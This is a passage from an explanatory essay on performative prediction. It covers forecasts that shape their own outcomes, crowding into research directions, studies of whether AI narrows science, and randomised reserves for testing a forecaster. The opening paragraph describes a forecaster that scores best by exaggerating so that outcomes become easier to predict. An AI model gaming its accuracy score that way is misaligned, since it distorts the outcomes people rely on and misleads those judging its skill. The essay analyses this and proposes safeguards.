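The forecaster scores best by exaggerating, because this moves both success rates further from 50 percent and makes individual results easier to predict. The advantage is tiny here, but it grows with the forecaster's influence. If each point of forecast moved the success rates by 0.35 points instead of 0.2, the best-scoring forecast would be 83 percent, and the actual rate would be 72 percent.

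Retraining settles in this example because outcomes respond only mildly to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles whenever outcomes respond weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, and that it can fail to settle otherwise.

A forecast can fail because too many groups act on it. Suppose research direction A has 120 points of easy gains left and B has 80, and 100 groups each choose one direction and split its gains equally with the others there. With 50 groups in each, A yields 2.4 points per group and B yields 1.6. A judge announces that A yields more, and 90 groups choose it. A now yields about 1.3 points per group and B yields 8, so the judge favours B in the next announcement and the groups rush back.

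The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that effects like this invalidated published economic forecasts in general. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts how three later scholars argued that a forecast can allow for its own effect as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. In the crowding example, a forecast of 2 points for both directions would come true if 60 groups chose A and 40 chose B, but a judge that only names a winner cannot make that forecast.

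Trusting a forecast can also mean neglecting the alternative that would have disproved it. This can happen across a whole field as well as inside an automated system that never runs the projects its judge ranks low. A direction that the field neglects lacks software, trained students and follow-up work, so the few groups that still try it may get poor results, which then seem to confirm the forecast.

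### Are AI tools narrowing research?

If many researchers consulted similar AI systems about what to work on, they might crowd into the same topics. No large study seems to have measured this effect, but several have looked at whether papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics.

Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, since accepted by *Nature*). They placed the papers in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less of this space than samples of papers that did not. There was also 22 percent less engagement among papers citing the same AI-based work than among papers citing the same non-AI work. The most likely reason for the clustering is that AI works best where data are plentiful,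 since neither a topic's earlier impact nor its funding priority explained where AI spread. Individual scientists still had good reason to use AI, because those who did received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar pattern in 227 million scholarly works. In most fields, the five biggest topics' share of works was about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI than among those that didn't. The gap was smaller in computer science.

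Both studies compare AI-based papers with other papers, so neither shows that whole fields have narrowed. A new cluster of AI papers can form while other research continues as before. Individual papers in a cluster can also be original. According to *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), papers using AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for unusual combinations of earlier knowledge.

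Studies of whole fields have found little narrowing that began with language models:

- Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It shrank in computer science, but the decline began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. An apparent decline in biomedicine came largely from standard passages about licences and authors' roles.
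- Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5 percent of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4 percent in 2022, and papers became less concentrated in a few topics. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI explored more, but they had already done so before 2022.
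- Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that scientists who began writing with language models went on to cite more books, and newer and slightly less-cited work. Their data end in June 2024, and like Zheng and colleagues they cannot show that the models caused the change.

These scientists mostly chose their own topics and used AI for writing, searching or analysis. The evidence for narrowing is stronger when AI chooses the ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had five agent systems generate 219,655 research ideas, each starting from a handful of papers. Although the agents were told to produce novel ideas, their ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than human papers in the same research area. Mathematics was the only one of 12 fields without this gap. Ideas from different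 language models were also closer together than the human papers, so consulting several models might not solve the problem.

Tang and Yang also compared the ideas with the most common keywords in the following year's papers. The AI ideas covered 28.5 percent of them, and human papers that built on the same starting papers covered 36.5 percent. The comparison favours the humans, who wrote later and could read newer work. It also rewards popularity, so a low score doesn't always mean worse ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) finds that agents take up a research community's directions, and often its problems and motivations, but propose different methods. Following their advice might therefore lead more people to work on popular problems, but with somewhat more varied methods.

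More capable AI could reverse the effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two theoretical models by Joshua Gans in which AI fills the gaps between existing pieces of knowledge. In these models, weak or moderate AI makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists do more incremental research. Only sufficiently capable AI leads them to more novel work. The field-wide data end in 2025, before AI began solving famous open problems in large numbers.

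### Scoring a forecast that people follow

When people act on a forecast, its accuracy may be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Suppose projects in research areas A and B are equally likely to set a record, and a laboratory divides its projects to match a forecast. If the forecaster predicts that 70 percent of next year's records will come from A, the laboratory puts 70 percent of its projects there, and A produces about 70 percent of the records. A forecast of 30 percent would have been just as accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples of a related problem, in which predictions influence outcomes and match them perfectly on average, but explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

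*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as an intervention, like a medical treatment. Doctors assign a treatment at random to separate its effect from the condition of the patients who receive it. A laboratory can do something similar by reserving part of its effort for randomly chosen projects.

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 projects a year and its judge expects a success rate of 60 percent in A and 20 percent in B. The laboratory would normally put everything into A, but it gives 10 places to B projects drawn at random from the proposals it would have turned down. If the judge is right, it should expect about 4 fewer successes than the 60 it would otherwise get. If B's true success rate is 50 percent, the laboratory has a 62 percent chance of seeing at least 5 successes among the 10, compared with 3 percent if the judge is right.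 After two years and 20 such projects, it would have an 87 percent chance of detecting the error with a test equally hard to pass by luck. A smaller error, such as a true rate of 30 percent, would take much longer to detect.

The draw has to be random because staff would otherwise pick the most promising B projects, and the results would partly reflect their skill at choosing. For a fair comparison, the laboratory should also draw some A projects at random, since the judge normally lets through only those it ranks highest.

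One laboratory's reserve cannot show how B would perform with the support of a whole field, including shared software and many other groups to learn from. A large funder could come closer by reserving enough money for several groups to work on the same neglected direction for a few years. It could also keep a random half of its forecasts sealed until the results are in. If the published forecasts proved more accurate than the sealed ones by more than chance would explain, the difference would estimate how much publication had helped them come true.
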